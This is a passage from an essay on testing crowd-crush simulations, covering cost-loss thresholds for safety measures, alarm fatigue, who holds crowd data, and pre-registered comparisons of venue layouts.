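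If the hand calculation scored 0.098 on the 200 gates, the simulation's skill against it would be only 0.06, compared with 0.16 against the base rate. An organiser might reasonably decide that this small gain isn't worth the consultant's fee. The gain could be much larger at a complicated site with crossing streams, and the test would show that too.

### When a small chance justifies action

Weather forecasters use a simple rule to decide whether a forecast is worth acting on. A precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger comes. Without it, the danger causes a loss *L* with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting pays if *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or

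*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a crush would cause a loss of €50 million, counting deaths, injuries and their consequences. The figure is invented, and putting a money value on lives is contentious, but a city makes such a judgement when it decides how many stewards to pay for.

| Measure | Cost | Pays if the chance of a crush is above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra stewards | €5,000 | 0.01% |
| One-way system with barriers | €50,000 | 0.1% |
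| Cancelling the event | €5 million | 10% |

An event flagged by the hypothetical classifier described earlier has a 0.18 per cent chance of a crush, so its expected loss is €90,000. That justifies spending €50,000 on the one-way system, even though more than 99.8 per cent of such alarms are false. Across all 10,000 events, the city would spend about €25 million on roughly 500 flagged events and prevent losses of €45 million on average. The same flag would be far from enough to justify cancelling an event.

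The result depends on assumptions that nobody can currently check. If the one-way system prevents only half of the crushes, the chance of a crush needed to justify it doubles to 0.2 per cent, and an alarm is no longer enough reason to use it. If crushes happen at one event in 50,000 instead of one in 10,000, the chance at a flagged event falls to about 0.04 per cent, and the measure costs more than it saves. Whether the alarm is worth having therefore depends on the base rate, which the crush databases cannot supply.

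The rule also leaves out the fact that the organiser pays for the barriers, while the victims and the public bear most of the loss. An organiser that counts only its own losses will set a much higher threshold than a city would, which is an argument for the licensing authority to set it.

### False alarms and warnings that work

The calculation assumes that people respond to every alarm. If stewards tire of false alarms and act on only one in three, without being able to tell which ones matter, the city's net gain falls from about €20 million to €7 million. Planners can limit this alarm fatigue by matching the response to the probability of a crush. A flag raised months ahead might lead only to a second look at the exits, which costs little and can become routine. An alarm that sends stewards running to a gate should be much rarer.

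If organizers act on a warning and prevent a crush, nobody can observe whether the crush would have happened if they had not acted. The same problem arises when doctors treat a patient whom a model has flagged, and Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report which treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. A crowd validation would likewise need a log of every measure taken, such as closing a gate or diverting a stream of people, and the time of each.

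The modeller can also register two forecasts for each event, such as a 30 per cent chance of dangerous density with the current gate and 5 per cent with a wider one. The researchers then score the forecast for whichever gate the organisers used. If a city has too few stewards for all its borderline sites, it could assign them by lot and compare the sites with and without stewards to measure their effect. Using a lottery would be unacceptable for a site that already looks clearly dangerous.

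A new system can also run silently, with its forecasts recorded in the register but not sent to the organisers. This gives the cleanest evidence. It is defensible while nobody knows whether the forecasts are any good, provided that someone independent sees them and can step in when one gives a high chance of serious danger.

### Who holds the data

Most of the data for such a test already exist, but they are in different hands.

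| Data | Usual holder | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Site plans, gate widths, stewarding plans | Organisers and licensing offices | Security, fear of liability |
| Ticket sales and gate counts | Organisers and ticket companies | Commercial secrecy |
| Passenger numbers | Transport operators | Commercial secrecy, travel records of individuals |
| Phone-based crowd estimates | Phone companies and map apps | Location privacy, phones not carried or not counted |
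| Video | Police, venues, stations | Identifiable faces |
| Emergency calls and patient records | Police, ambulance and first-aid services | Confidential personal details |

Few data sets on very large crowds were available when Wijermans and colleagues did their review, and they saw this as a main reason developers struggle to validate models. Some groups have since made data public, including Dufour and colleagues, who released walking tracks and surveys from the Festival of Lights in Lyon.

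For Davidich and Köster's study, the German railway operator recorded passengers and shared footage whose resolution was too low to identify anyone. That was good enough for a station with less than one person per square metre. In a packed crowd, where each head covers only a few pixels, blurring the video enough to protect people may also make it impossible to count them. For dense crowds, it might be better for the police or the venue to extract positions and densities themselves and release only those. An independent checker would see a sample of the original video.

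Fear of liability may be harder to overcome than privacy concerns. A festival that reports a near miss gives evidence to anyone who later sues it, while its competitors can stay silent. A licensing authority could make reporting a condition of the permit, or a neutral body could collect reports in confidence and publish them without names. Such reports are needed because many people who manage crowds learn mainly by practice, according to *A roadmap for the future of crowd safety research and practice* (Haghani, Coughlan and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between academics and people who run events.

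### Comparing plans without forecasting the event

Many modellers would object that they never promised what this test requires. Mai and colleagues point out that most existing crowd simulations help people judge the effect of changes to a building or site. A planner can learn a lot from that without a probability. Davidich and Köster similarly think that simulations can support decisions a few minutes ahead. Because arrivals change so quickly, they see longer-term results as only some of the possible outcomes, useful for gaining "virtual experience" and analysing risk. Haghani and colleagues also treat planning as one of several layers of protection, alongside regulation, control on the day, an informed public and emergency response. A planning tool need not be perfect if the other layers work.

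This is a good defence of simulation, and in some cases it is enough. If two plans differ only in the width of a gate, the wider gate will be at least as good for nearly any crowd, and a simulation can show roughly how much difference the width makes. An organiser who watches the simulated queue reach the station steps may also notice a problem that a drawing would not have shown.

But the better plan can depend on how many people come. In an invented example, plan A has a waiting area of 600 square metres and a passage that carries 320 people a minute. Plan B has twice the waiting area, but its passage carries 300. Both areas start with one person per square metre. If 400 people arrive each minute, plan A's area reaches five people per square metre after 30 minutes and plan B's after 48, so B is safer. If 330 arrive each minute, A takes four hours and B less than three, so A is safer. The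 ranking changes at 340 arrivals a minute, so a planner who expects about that number needs an attendance forecast to choose.

The comparison also needs a measure suited to crushes. *Evaluating and Comparing Crowd Simulations* (2024) presents a web-based tool that lets users build up to four versions of a site and compare them with a single score, based on features such as simulated time and average speed. Such a score suits evacuations, but for crushes it could favour a layout that empties two minutes sooner by packing people together at one door.

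Comparisons of plans are least reliable at the densities where crushes happen. He et al. left simulated crowds out of their training data because they judged that existing simulators fail to produce realistic movement at extremely high density. The two simulations of the Love Parade disagreed about whether removing the police cordons would have helped, which is the kind of question a comparison of plans should answer.

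A claim that one plan is safer than another is a prediction that researchers can test without waiting for a disaster, because venues often change their entrances between seasons. Before such a change, the modeller registers which layout will have the lower peak density. Afterwards, the team compares the peak densities in the two seasons, allowing for differences in attendance. Random guessing would get 15 or more out of 20 such comparisons right only about 2 per cent of the time, so 20 changed entrances would be enough to test whether the simulation does better than chance. Researchers should also make the same 20 predictions with the hand calculation, for comparison.
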